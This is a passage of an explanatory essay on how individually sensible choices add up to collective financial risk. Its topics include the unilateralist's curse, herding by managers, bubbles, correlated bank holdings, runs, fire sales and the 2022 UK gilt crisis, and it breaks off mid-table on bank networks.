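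Economists call this the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, uses it to introduce a related problem that arises when any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that the group will take such a step too often if each member acts on their own judgement. This can happen even if every member cares only about the common good.

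Suppose the step would be harmful, and each of *n* members independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that they all hold back is 0.9*ⁿ*, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9*ⁿ*.

| Number of people able to act | Probability that at least one takes the harmful step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

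With five members, the risk is about four times as high as with one, even though no member is more reckless. If the group acted only when at least three members thought the step was safe, the risk would fall below 1 percent.

These figures assume that the members make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same flawed report, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the probability stays at 10 percent however many members there are. Shared information therefore reduces this danger, but it also makes the members' agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

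The members can misjudge a step without reasoning badly, but someone who understands the problem can allow for it. An experienced bidder offers less than her estimate because she knows she will tend to win when that estimate is too high. Similarly, someone who discovers that four equally competent people have chosen not to act should ask what they noticed that she missed. In this sense, the unilateralist's curse does involve the error of treating one's own judgement as though nobody else had considered the question.

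*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on GreaterWrong, argues that critics of independent action overlook its benefits. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their preference for conformity. Requiring agreement can also block beneficial steps. If a step would be beneficial and each of five people has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, a rule that all five must agree would block it 41 percent of the time, while a rule that any one of them may act would block it only once in 100,000 times. Independent action is therefore most dangerous when the possible harm far exceeds the possible benefit and is hard to reverse.

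In a housing boom, the most optimistic buyer gets the house and the most optimistic lender makes the loan. People who think houses are overpriced can decline to buy, but they can't easily sell houses they don't own. Prices may then reflect optimists' views more than the average person's, especially if optimists can borrow heavily.

### What housing-finance insiders believed

Such explanations apply to 2008 only if the people who made and sold risky mortgages were optimistic. Many critics suspect that they knew a crash was coming and continued because they were making money. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by examining what people in the business did with their own homes. A manager may sell a doubtful security because it increases her bonus, but she has good reason to be careful when buying her own house.

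Cheng and colleagues selected 400 mid-level managers from the registration list of a 2006 conference on securitisation, which is the bundling of loans into securities for investors. They compared these managers with 400 share analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts were a useful comparison because they worked for similar financial firms and their pay was also rising. The researchers used public records to find out when the people in each group had bought and sold homes between 2000 and 2010.

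If the managers had foreseen the crash, they would have been expected to sell homes before it or at least avoid buying more. In 2005 they were less likely than the analysts or lawyers to sell a home without replacing it. The managers bought about 12 second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners that year, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After Cheng and colleagues accounted for age and existing second homes, the difference between managers and analysts remained statistically significant, but the difference between managers and lawyers did not.

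The managers' purchases and sales also turned out badly. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's return with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. All three groups did worse than this, and the managers fell short by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts. Managers at firms that issued mortgage securities did about 6 percentage points worse than managers at firms that bought them. If the issuers were knowingly selling worthless securities to their customers, they apparently didn't use that knowledge when buying and selling their own homes.

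High pay does not seem to explain the purchases. If the managers had expected their bonuses to end soon, they might have bought more cautiously relative to their incomes than the other groups, but they did not. They also sold many of their boom-time purchases in 2007 and 2008, which suggests they had been too optimistic about their future incomes.

This is good evidence that the average manager did not expect a general fall in house prices. It is much weaker evidence of what managers thought about subprime loans (loans to people with poor credit histories), because they were unlikely to have such loans themselves. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people in the industry called some mortgage securities garbage. A manager could believe that a borrower was unlikely to repay but that the rising value of the house would cover the loss. Such a manager might be sincere about house prices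 and still mislead an investor about a loan.

Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments either, so some managers may have protected themselves by betting against housing. But that would have been difficult because there was almost no working market for direct bets on house prices.

The home purchases do not show why the managers were optimistic. Extrapolation alone would not explain why they bought more than analysts who had seen the same rise in prices. One possible reason, based on Bénabou's model, is that people whose jobs depended on mortgages had more to lose by facing bad news. Another is selection, since people already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to choose a career in mortgages.

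Foote and colleagues provide more direct evidence of what insiders believed. In August 2005, Lehman Brothers analysts estimated losses on a pool of new subprime loans under different assumptions about house prices.

| Annual change in house prices | Probability, according to Lehman | Loss on the loans |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of about 5% or more | 80% | 1–6% |
| No change | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall of 5% | 5% | 17.1% |

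The analysts understood the danger in subprime loans quite well. They named the last scenario "meltdown" and recognised that it would cause massive losses on all but the safest securities, but they underestimated its probability. Even using the highest loss in the first row, the average loss across the scenarios is only about 7 percent. By 2012, forecasters expected similar loans to lose about 22 percent.

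Over the long run, house prices had risen only about 1 percent a year faster than inflation, so even Lehman's central forecast was optimistic. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who had never traded mortgages, made $15 billion largely because he noticed this. He and a colleague compared recent prices with the trend since 1975 and concluded that prices would have to fall by almost 40 percent to return to it. That calculation required no inside knowledge, which makes it harder to argue that professional investors had gathered as much evidence as the stakes justified. But academic economists at the time disagreed about whether house prices were too high, so the right conclusion was less obvious than it seems now.

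The losses also suggest that many insiders were sincere. Of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008, six owned companies that had made such loans. A bank's losses are only weak evidence of what its managers believed, since they may have collected large bonuses before the crash. But executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns had put their own money into two of its funds, which invested heavily in subprime securities and lost enormous sums in 2007.

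Sincere optimism doesn't settle who was to blame. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that Foote and colleagues overlook ordinary home buyers, who bet several times their wealth in a market they had little chance of being well informed about. It argues that regulators should not escape blame just because many professional investors were also wrong.

Optimism could also persist inside a firm that had the evidence to correct it. At the Swiss bank UBS, mortgage analysts reported in 2005 that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out some of the riskier subprime securities. Meanwhile, the bank was creating and buying collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, which were new securities built largely from those riskier ones. CDO analysts generally relied on past market data, in which such securities had rarely got into trouble at the same time. Those data did not include a nationwide fall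 in house prices, which would affect nearly all the securities at once. Foote and colleagues do not know why the mortgage analysts failed to warn others at the bank, but suggest that employees who saw the danger may have had no incentive to speak up, or that nobody listened to them.

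## Why people who see the danger carry on

Some of the people who kept lending and buying before 2008 had doubts. The best known is Chuck Prince, chief executive of Citigroup, then the largest bank in the United States. In July 2007 he told the Financial Times that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". According to Time, he also said that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but he thought there was too much money around for trouble in subprime mortgages to stop it.

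People often quote Prince's remark as proof that bankers saw the mortgage crash coming. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), he said he had been talking about loans to private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money. Banks had competed so hard for this business that the terms had become quite unfavourable to them. He had no similar worry about mortgages. He said he did not know about the mortgage securities that later did Citigroup the most damage, and that they would not have alarmed him if he had. *Citigroup bosses under fire for role in credit meltdown* (Foley, 2010) reports that the bank held $43 billion of them and wrote off $30 billion. Prince is a good example of someone who carried on despite his doubts, but those doubts were about private equity loans rather than mortgages.

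### Why Prince thought Citigroup could not stop

In *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, Prince says it was "not credible for one institution to unilaterally back away" from these loans. At a public hearing in April 2010, he compared a securities firm to a baseball team whose players have no contracts. He said that if he had told his bankers to stay out of the business for a year, they would have left for other firms. The banks also could not agree among themselves to tighten their terms. Prince told the inquiry that lawyers would have warned him he could go to jail for trying.

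At a dinner at the New York Federal Reserve in the summer of 2007, Chuck Prince of Citigroup suggested that regulators direct all the banks to tighten up. This looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which a bank would like every bank to be careful but does not want to be careful alone. *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010), a Naked Capitalism blog post, doubted that he had made the request, but Hank Paulson describes it in his memoir and dates the dinner to 26 June. US regulators issued guidance on leveraged lending in 2013. Two of them, the OCC and the FDIC, withdrew it on 5 December 2025 (Jacobs, *OCC and FDIC Rescind Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*). They now expect banks to follow general principles of sound lending (OCC, 2025).

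Prince had an obvious interest in describing restraint as impossible. Citigroup also had a simpler reason to keep going, since it had just had the best six months in its 200-year history. But several lines of research suggest that the pressure he described is real, even if "impossible" is too strong.

### Being wrong together

In chapter 12 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes concluded that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". He argued that when a professional investor ignores the crowd, people think he was rash if he succeeds and show him little mercy if he fails.

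Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, turned this idea into a model. In the model, managers may ignore what they privately know and copy one another, which is bad for society but can be good for their careers. They copy because of what employers will think of them, unlike people in an information cascade, who copy because they want to make the right choice.

Suppose half of all managers are able, but nobody knows which half, including the managers. Two managers each study an investment that is equally likely to succeed or fail. Able managers all reach the same finding, which is right 80 percent of the time. The findings of the others are no better than a coin toss. If each manager acts on their own finding, employers who later see the result should judge the second manager like this:

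| Second manager's choice | Chance that the second manager is able |
|---|---|
| Right, and the same as the first manager's | 65% |
| Right, but different | 53% |
| Wrong, but the same | 46% |
| Wrong, and different | 13% |

A mistake does little harm to a manager's reputation if other managers make it too, but more harm if the manager is wrong alone, because able managers make the same mistakes as one another.

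Suppose the first manager invests, but the second manager's finding is unfavourable. The two findings are equally reliable, so she thinks success and failure are equally likely. If she refuses to invest, employers will put the chance that she is able at either 53 or 13 percent, an average of 33. If she copies the first manager, employers who realise that she would have done so whatever she found will learn nothing about her, and her rating will stay at 50 percent, so she invests.

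This can cost her clients money. Say the investment earns them 10 if it succeeds and loses them 30 if it fails. They are better off without it if the chance of failure is above 25 percent. If the second manager has other reasons to expect failure, but employers still judge her the same way, refusing helps her reputation only when she is at least about 92 percent sure the investment will fail. Between those two figures, she has a career reason to make an investment that she expects to lose her clients' money.

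Scharfstein and Stein thought this kind of herding happens only when able managers have related findings, as in the example. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it can happen without that condition. A manager who only wants to look right may copy an earlier choice because copying makes her more likely to be right. In practice, this makes it hard to tell whether someone is copying to learn or to protect a career.

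*Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), by Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison, found that younger managers were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs after poor results, and that they held more conventional portfolios. This fits the theory that people follow the crowd to protect reputations that are still open to question, although younger managers may also have less confidence in their own judgement.

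The same worry may affect people who do not invest. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission cites a study arguing that many economists stayed neutral on house prices partly because they would not risk their reputations by saying there was a bubble. A bubble is a price far above what an asset's future income can justify.

### Pay that rewards hidden risk

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole. He argued that investment managers gained more from good results than they lost from bad ones, and that clients judged them against their peers. Managers therefore had reason to take tail risks, which are small chances of very large losses, because the extra income in ordinary years looked like skill. They also had reason to take the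 same risks as their peers, since a manager who did so could not fall far behind.

Suppose a fund sells insurance against a market crash. In 19 years out of 20 it earns 2 percentage points more than its rivals, and in the other year it earns 50 points less. On average, the strategy costs clients 0.6 points a year. But the fund has about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without a crash, and during those years its manager looks better than a careful rival and collects larger bonuses. The rival can lose clients to the fund even while understanding exactly what is wrong with its strategy.

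Rajan's audience was mostly unconvinced. The conference was a tribute to Alan Greenspan, the retiring head of the Federal Reserve, who had long argued that new financial products spread risk more safely. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's basic premise "largely misguided". The Princeton economist Alan Blinder was one of the few who defended it.

The crisis made the warning look right, but it did not show that pay was the main cause. Prince told the hearing that he had kept almost all the Citigroup shares he had acquired over nearly 30 years, and had watched them fall from $50 to less than $1. Members of the commission pointed out that he had also kept his salary and bonuses. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives had more to lose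 alongside shareholders. That counts against any theory in which top executives knowingly took bad risks for money, but less so against Rajan's argument, which was mainly about the managers who chose the investments.

### Not knowing when others will sell

A trader who invests her own money has no employer to impress, but she may still hold an asset she knows is overpriced. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier explain why in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003). In their model, professional traders discover one after another that a price is too high, but none of them knows how many others noticed before her. No single trader can bring the price down, and the bubble bursts only when enough of them have sold.

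Suppose it takes ten months for all the traders to notice that the price is too high, each sells six months after noticing, and the price collapses once half of them have sold. Half have noticed by month 5 and sold by month 11, when the crash comes. Only those who noticed in the first five months get out in time. A trader who has just noticed knows only that the crash is between one and eleven months away. If she sells at once, she gives up at least one month of gains and possibly eleven. The price keeps rising in the last month before the crash, even though every trader knows by then that it is too high.

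Whether she should wait depends on three quantities. Let *g* be the extra return she earns each month by staying in, *b* the share of the price that would disappear in a crash, and *h* the chance of a crash that month. Staying in is worthwhile, roughly, as long as

*g* > *h* × *b*

If an asset gains 2 percent a month and would lose 30 percent in a crash, an investor should hold it until the monthly chance of a crash reaches about 6.7 percent. If the loss would be 50 percent, she should sell when that chance reaches 4 percent.

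Abreu and Brunnermeier also show why a bubble can burst after minor news. Traders who want to sell when others do need a signal they can all see, and almost any public event will do, even one that contains no information about the asset's value.

In this model, over-optimistic investors, rather than informed traders, create the bubble. They keep pushing the price up and bear much of the loss. So the model explains why well-informed people might fail to stop a bubble, but it is not an example of a collapse in which everybody reasoned well.

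### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel tested the idea in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004). Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions, and their managers should be among the investors best able to recognise a bubble and bet against it. The paper uses the funds' official reports of their shareholdings from 1998 to 2000, when technology share prices soared and then collapsed.

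The hedge funds invested heavily in technology shares rather than betting against them as a group. They also tended to reduce their holdings of particular shares before those shares fell, so they gained from much of the rise and avoided much of the decline. Investors who were just caught up in the excitement would probably not have sold so well. The funds did not have to report short positions, which are bets that a price will fall, but their returns also suggested that they stood to gain overall if technology shares rose.

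This is the best evidence that informed investors sometimes ride a bubble, but it does not show what any manager believed. A fund that bought whatever was rising and sold whatever had begun to weaken might have produced a similar record without recognising a bubble.

### Bubbles in the laboratory

In a real market, nobody knows exactly what an asset is worth, so it is hard to prove that a price is too high. Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams avoided this problem in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (1988). They gave participants cash and shares in an imaginary asset and let them trade for real money over a fixed number of periods, usually 15.

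In a typical version, each share paid 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents with equal probability at the end of every period, and was worthless after the last one. The average payment was 24 cents, so a share was worth 24 cents times the number of payments left, falling from $3.60 at the start to 24 cents before the final payment. The experimenters told everyone the rules. Prices should have fallen steadily, but in 14 of the 22 experiments they rose well above this value and then crashed.

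One explanation is that participants understood the asset's value but hoped to sell to someone who would pay more. Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott tested this in *Nonspeculative Bubbles in Experimental Asset Markets* (2001) by preventing participants from reselling what they bought. Bubbles still appeared, so some buyers must have made mistakes. They also found that participants traded partly because they had nothing else to do.

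But doubts about other people also matter. In *To See Is to Believe* (2014), Stephen Cheung, Morten Hedegaard and Stefan Palan trained participants to understand how the asset's value declined. Prices stayed closer to that value when participants also knew that everyone else had received the training. Both groups had the same training, so the difference came from what participants expected others to do. The experiment, in which researchers could control what people knew, supports the idea behind Abreu and Brunnermeier's model.

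Smith and his colleagues found that bubbles were less common, but still occurred, among participants who had traded in such a market before. Later experiments found that when the same group trades together repeatedly, prices are usually close to the true value by the third market. In *Bubbles and Experience* (2005), Martin Dufwenberg, Tobias Lindqvist and Evan Moore replaced some members of experienced groups with newcomers. Bubbles remained small even when only a third of the traders had experience.

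Experience gives traders limited protection against bubbles. When Reshmaan Hussam, David Porter and Vernon Smith gave experienced traders more cash and a riskier asset in *Thar She Blows* (2008), bubbles came back. The traders had apparently learned how one market behaved. Outside the laboratory, crashes may be decades apart and may involve different assets.

### The cost of leaving early

An investor who leaves a bubble too early can be right that prices are too high and still lose their business. Julian Robertson, who ran the hedge fund firm Tiger Management, largely refused to buy expensive technology shares in the late 1990s. His returns fell behind, and clients withdrew billions of dollars. On 30 March 2000, he announced that he was closing his funds, less than three weeks after the Nasdaq, the main index of American technology shares, peaked.

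Staying in the market was also dangerous. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's Quantum Fund, had bought technology shares despite his doubts about their prices, and lost heavily when they fell that spring. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said afterwards, meaning that they had expected the boom to last a little longer.

Some other investors who left early survived. Jeremy Grantham's investment firm GMO also avoided technology shares and lost many clients, but enough stayed for the firm to recover after the crash. Grantham's beliefs were similar to Robertson's, but his clients were willing to wait longer.

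Banks could also leave a risky market. In 2005 Ed Clark, chief executive of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, decided to get out of complex credit products, which he later said were too hard to understand. The bank avoided most of the losses that other large banks suffered on them. Leaving was easier for Toronto-Dominion than for Citigroup, because it earned most of its money from ordinary banking and could do without its specialist traders. Prince would have had to shrink a much more important part of his bank just after a record half-year, and explain to shareholders why its rivals were still making the loans.

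## How similar positions turn losses into a collapse

Toronto-Dominion was safer in 2008 partly because it no longer owned the same assets as other large banks. When many firms own the same assets, one piece of bad news hits them all, and what each firm does to protect itself can add to the losses of the rest. Firms sometimes end up with the same assets because each is trying to be safe, even if none of them is greedy or following a fashion.

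### How diversification makes banks alike

Suppose two banks can each absorb a loss of 10. Each can buy one of two assets, or half of each. In a given year, each asset has an 8 percent chance of losing 15 and a 2 percent chance of losing 30, independently of the other.

| | Each bank holds one asset | Each bank holds half of both |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
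| Chance that exactly one bank fails | 18% | 0% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 4.6% |

A bank with one asset fails whenever that asset makes a loss. A bank that owns half of each asset survives if only one of them loses 15, because its share of the loss is 7.5. It fails if either asset loses 30, which happens in about 4 percent of years, or if both lose 15, which happens in 0.6 percent. Diversifying therefore cuts a bank's risk of failure by more than half. But when both banks diversify this way, they own the same assets, so they always fail together.

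A bank that cares about its own survival should diversify no matter what the other bank does, so the only equilibrium is for both to diversify. The chance that both fail rises from 1 to 2.8 percent when the first bank diversifies, and to 4.6 percent when the second does. Neither bank makes its rival more likely to fail by diversifying. The harm falls on outsiders, such as a borrower who could have gone to the other bank if just one had closed. *Inefficient diversification*, a theoretical paper, identifies a similar harm to depositors.

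In this example, diversification reduces the total number of failures, but society still loses from it if a double failure is more than five times as bad as a single one. A difference that large is plausible for banks, since the survivors can take over the customers of one failed bank but not of many. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) shows more generally that when a systemic crisis has extra costs, full diversification is no longer desirable, and the best amount may be very small.

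The danger comes from every bank spreading its money in the same way, but this does not mean that banks should put everything into one asset. Haldane and May write in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* that financial firms before 2008 designed increasingly elaborate instruments to earn good returns with seemingly little risk to themselves, and paid almost no attention to the effect on the whole system.

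### Why firms may prefer to fail together

Banks may also make the same investments because they expect the government to be more likely to rescue them if many fail together than if one fails alone. Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer set out the reasoning in *Too Many to Fail* (2007). If one bank fails, healthy banks can buy it, and the government can let its owners lose their money. If most banks fail, nobody has enough money left to buy them, and a rescue becomes the least bad choice.

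In the two-bank example, suppose the government rescues the banks only if both fail. If they hold different assets, each bank's owners face a 9 percent chance of failing alone and losing everything. If both banks put all their money into the same asset, each still fails 10 percent of the time, but never alone, so the government always rescues them when they fail. The owners' gain comes entirely at the expense of taxpayers, whose chance of having to pay for a rescue rises from 1 to 10 percent.

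In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012), Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole consider a central bank that can cut interest rates to help everyone who depends on short-term loans, rather than particular banks. Low rates have drawbacks for the rest of the economy, so the central bank cuts them for this purpose only if many banks are in trouble. Short-term borrowing therefore becomes safer for each bank as more banks do it.

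Firms also have a reason to hold different assets from their competitors. A firm that has to sell when everyone else is selling gets a poor price, while a firm with spare cash can buy cheaply. *Systemic Liquidation Risk and the Diversity-Diversification Trade-Off* (Wagner, 2011) shows that investors who expect this may rationally give up some diversification to avoid holding the same assets as others. Whether this incentive is stronger than the incentive to be similar depends partly on how confident firms are of a rescue.

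It is hard to tell how much the hope of rescue influenced any particular bank. Banks may also have chosen similar investments because they wanted to diversify, shared the same optimistic forecast or feared looking foolish alone.

### Runs on sound banks

Two processes can turn firms' losses into a collapse. The older one is the bank run. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) that a run can destroy a sound bank even if every depositor behaves sensibly.

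Imagine a bank with 100 depositors who have each put in £100. It has lent out the whole £10,000 and will get back £11,000 at the end of the year, enough to pay each depositor £110. Depositors can ask for their £100 back at any time, but to raise cash early the bank has to sell loans for 70 pence in the pound.

If everyone else waits, a depositor gets £110 by waiting and £100 by withdrawing. If everyone else rushes to withdraw, the bank sells all its loans for £7,000 and can pay only the first 70 people in the queue, so anyone who waits gets nothing. Everyone waiting and everyone withdrawing are therefore both equilibria, as in the stag hunt. A depositor who expects 18 or more of the others to withdraw does better to withdraw too, because the bank will have to sell so many loans cheaply that those who wait will get less than £100.

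Each withdrawal causes a loss for the other depositors. To pay out £100, the bank has to sell loans that would have brought in £157. The first depositor to leave gives up £10, and the other 99 lose about £47 between them. If everyone withdraws, loans that would have been worth £11,000 bring in only £7,000, even though no borrower has missed a payment.

Similar positions make runs worse because the natural buyers of a bank's loans are other banks. If those banks own the same kind of loans and also face nervous depositors, they have little cash to spare, and the price may be much lower than 70 pence. A depositor who sees one bank fail also has good reason to worry about another that made the same investments.

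### Forced selling and margin calls

A fire sale is forced selling that lowers prices and so forces other holders to sell. A borrower trying to keep its leverage steady sells when prices fall, as Adrian and Shin's bank did when it had to sell 9 in assets for every 1 it lost. The damage depends on how many others hold the same asset.

Suppose a fund owns £100 million of a bond and borrowed £80 million to buy it, so its leverage is 5. If the price falls 1 percent, the fund loses £1 million and has to sell £4 million of bonds to bring its leverage back to 5. If every £100 million of selling lowers the price by a further 1 percent, the results are roughly as follows.

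| Number of such funds | First round of selling | Further fall in price | Total fall in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4 million | 0.04% | 1.04% |
| 10 | £40 million | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 20 | £80 million | 0.8% | 5% |
| 25 | £100 million | 1% | Does not stop by itself |

If each further fall is a fraction *r* of the one before it, the total fall is the first fall multiplied by 1/(1 − *r*). With 10 funds *r* is 0.4, and with 20 it is 0.8, so doubling the number of funds triples the total fall. Each fund follows the same rule throughout and may not know how many others there are.

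Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen add the lenders' response in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009). When prices swing, lenders may be unable to tell whether the cause is bad news or forced selling, so they protect themselves by demanding larger margins. As Geanakoplos pointed out, this can force borrowers to sell even if they have lost nothing. The sales make prices swing more, which gives other lenders a reason to raise their margins.

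A seller pushes down the price of assets that others still hold, and their loss is the external cost. In the example, every £100 million of sales costs each of the other funds about £1 million. A lender that raises margins makes itself safer, but other borrowers and their lenders bear part of the cost.

Smaller margins leave lenders exposed when a borrower fails. After 2008, regulators made traders put up more collateral for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. In *Risks from leverage*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2022) called this reform essential because it helps stop one firm's failure from bringing down others. But it also means more firms need cash at the same time when markets become volatile. In March 2020, this happened to hedge funds with highly leveraged positions in US government bonds, and their selling added to the strain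 on one of the world's safest markets.

### The gilt crisis of September 2022

British pension schemes went through a fire sale in 2022 even though most were getting financially stronger. The schemes involved had promised their members set pensions, many due decades in the future. Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *Fire sales of safe assets*, describe a scheme that has promised to pay £100, adjusted for inflation, in 40 years. With inflation at 2 percent and interest rates at 3 percent, it needs £67.70 today. If interest rates fell to 2 percent, it would need the full £100.

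A scheme can protect itself against such a fall by buying gilts (British government bonds), whose prices rise when interest rates fall. But many schemes had less money than they needed, and also wanted shares and other investments that might grow faster. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds let them hold both gilts and these other investments. The scheme put in some of its money, and the fund borrowed more to buy gilts. Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that schemes had over £1 trillion in LDI strategies.

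His letter gives the example of a fund that has borrowed half the value of its gilts. If it owns £100 of gilts and owes £50, its capital is £50 and its leverage is 2. When gilt prices fall by 30 percent, the gilts are worth £70, the capital is £20 and the leverage is 3.5. To get back to 2, the fund must either get £15 from the pension scheme or sell £30 of gilts. The scheme itself might be better off, because higher interest rates have reduced the amount it needs for future pensions by more than its investments have lost.

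On Friday 23 September the government announced a package of tax cuts known as the mini-budget. Investors sold gilts, and yields rose. A bond's yield is the return to someone who buys it and keeps it until it matures. When the yield on a 20-year gilt rises by one percentage point, its price falls by about 20 percent. Long-term yields rose by 0.3 points on Friday, and 30-year yields rose by 0.5 points on Monday. The previous largest one-day rise, in records going back to 2000, was 0.29 points.

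On Monday, LDI managers told the Bank of England that if conditions got worse they would have to sell large quantities of gilts. Taken at face value, their warnings meant at least £50 billion of sales in a market that had been trading about £12 billion a day. On Tuesday, 30-year yields rose another 0.67 percentage points between morning and evening. Several managers said their funds were likely to run out of capital and start winding up the next day. The banks that had lent to the funds would then own the gilts and would probably sell them too.

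Late on Wednesday morning, the Bank announced that it would buy long-term gilts to give the funds time to raise money or sell in an orderly way. The 30-year yield fell by more than one percentage point that day. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts over 13 days.

### How much of the fall was due to forced selling

The mini-budget itself gave investors a reason to pay less for gilts, so the fall in price does not show how much damage the funds did. Pinter and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing gilts that matured at similar dates and traded in the same hour. LDI funds owned about 43 percent of the gilts in the third of the market where their share was highest, and about 3 percent in the third where it was lowest. News about the government's finances should affect similar gilts in much the same way, whoever owns them.

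At the worst point, forced selling had pushed the prices of gilts that LDI funds favoured about 7 percent below those of comparable gilts. The gap had closed by the end of October, which suggests the funds had not been selling because they knew something bad about those gilts. From this comparison, Pinter and colleagues estimate that forced selling caused at least half of the fall in long-term gilt prices. The estimate is rough, but the comparison is unusually good evidence of a fire sale.

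The case also passes the test from Goodhart's example, because a single fund could probably have sold everything with little effect on the price. The average fund in the study had only £1.25 billion of assets, about a tenth of a normal day's trading in long-term gilts. Together, the funds sold £25.3 billion of gilts in the five weeks after the mini-budget.

### Why wealthy pension schemes did not send cash

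The schemes had enough money to prevent the sales. At the height of the crisis, the LDI funds' debts were at most 15 to 20 percent of the combined balance sheet of the funds and the schemes that owned them. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (2024), an earlier article by the same economists, explains why that money did not help.

A scheme with £100 wants £150 of gilts. If it could borrow £50 directly and prices fell by 20 percent, it would have £120 of gilts against its £50 debt, so its lender would have little to worry about. Suppose instead that it puts £30 into an LDI fund, which borrows £120, and keeps the other £70 in cash. After the same fall, the fund's gilts are worth £120, exactly what it owes. The fund's lenders can claim only the fund's assets, so it has to sell gilts unless the scheme sends more cash. The scheme still has £70, but its trustees may have to approve a transfer, and the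 lenders want their money immediately.

Such delays were worst in pooled funds, where one manager typically invested for more than 20 small schemes. Breeden notes that these schemes usually had a week or two to pay, while prices were changing by the hour. The schemes also had limited liability, so they could refuse to put in more money and lose only what they had already invested.

Even a scheme with cash ready had a reason to hold back, because its contribution might be too small to save the fund if the others did not pay, and might not be needed if they did. Pinter and colleagues found that pooled funds sold about 13 percentage points more of their gilts than comparable funds with a single owner.

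Other institutions with similar investments came under less strain. British life insurers owed their debts directly, so all their assets backed those debts. The BIS, an organisation owned by central banks, reported that American and Dutch pension funds used pooled funds less and could draw on their own cash more quickly.

Outside buyers did not rush in either. Hedge funds had made large profits from the fall in gilt prices and could see that some gilts were unusually cheap relative to others. Trading records suggest that they may have delayed buying in the hope of catching the lowest price. This is the reverse of Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory of bubbles, in which traders delay selling in the hope of getting out near the peak.

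### Was the hedging prudent?

The schemes' strategy protected them against a fall in interest rates, as intended, but left them exposed to a rapid rise, when the fund would need cash long before the scheme benefited from cheaper pensions. Regulators and managers had considered this risk. In 2018 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee tested whether the schemes that used derivatives most could meet cash demands after a sudden rise of up to one percentage point, and Cunliffe reports that other tests used the same maximum. In September 2022 the 30-year yield rose by 1.6 points in a few days according to Cunliffe, or 1.3 according to Breeden.

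A one-point rise looked extreme compared with the previous two decades. But the funds had never all had to sell at once during that period, so historical prices didn't reflect the effect of their own selling. A manager who tested one fund against those prices could calculate correctly and still badly underestimate the danger. That mistake is more forgivable than not testing at all, but someone should have asked what would happen if every fund tried to sell.

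Experts disagree about what went wrong. Breeden blames poorly managed leverage. Pinter and colleagues think excessive leverage was probably not the main problem, because the debts were small compared with the schemes' assets. They put more weight on the separation between the funds and their owners. Clacher and Keating, in *Counting the costs of LDI six months after the crisis*, are far more critical of the strategy and estimate that it had cost £175 billion by the end of September 2022. That estimate is hard to interpret alone, because the schemes' pension promises had also become cheaper to meet.

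For the schemes as a group, the decision to hedge seems prudent, but the arrangements for getting cash to the funds seem less so. Leveraged hedge funds are now a concern in the gilt market as well as pension funds. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025) reports that hedge funds' leveraged positions in the gilt repo market had reached a record of nearly £100 billion that November, and that a small number of mostly American-managed funds held most of them.

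### Networks that absorb small losses and spread large ones

LDI funds hurt one another through the price of gilts, even without lending to one another. Banks can also pass on losses directly, because a bank that fails may not repay its debts to others. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi found that a dense network of such debts makes banks safer when losses are small but more vulnerable when they are large.

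Suppose nine banks can each absorb a loss of 10. One fails and passes on a loss, in equal shares, to the banks that have lent to it. In one version, every bank has lent to every other. In another, the banks form three separate groups of three.

| Loss passed on | All nine banks linked | Three separate groups |
|---|---|---|
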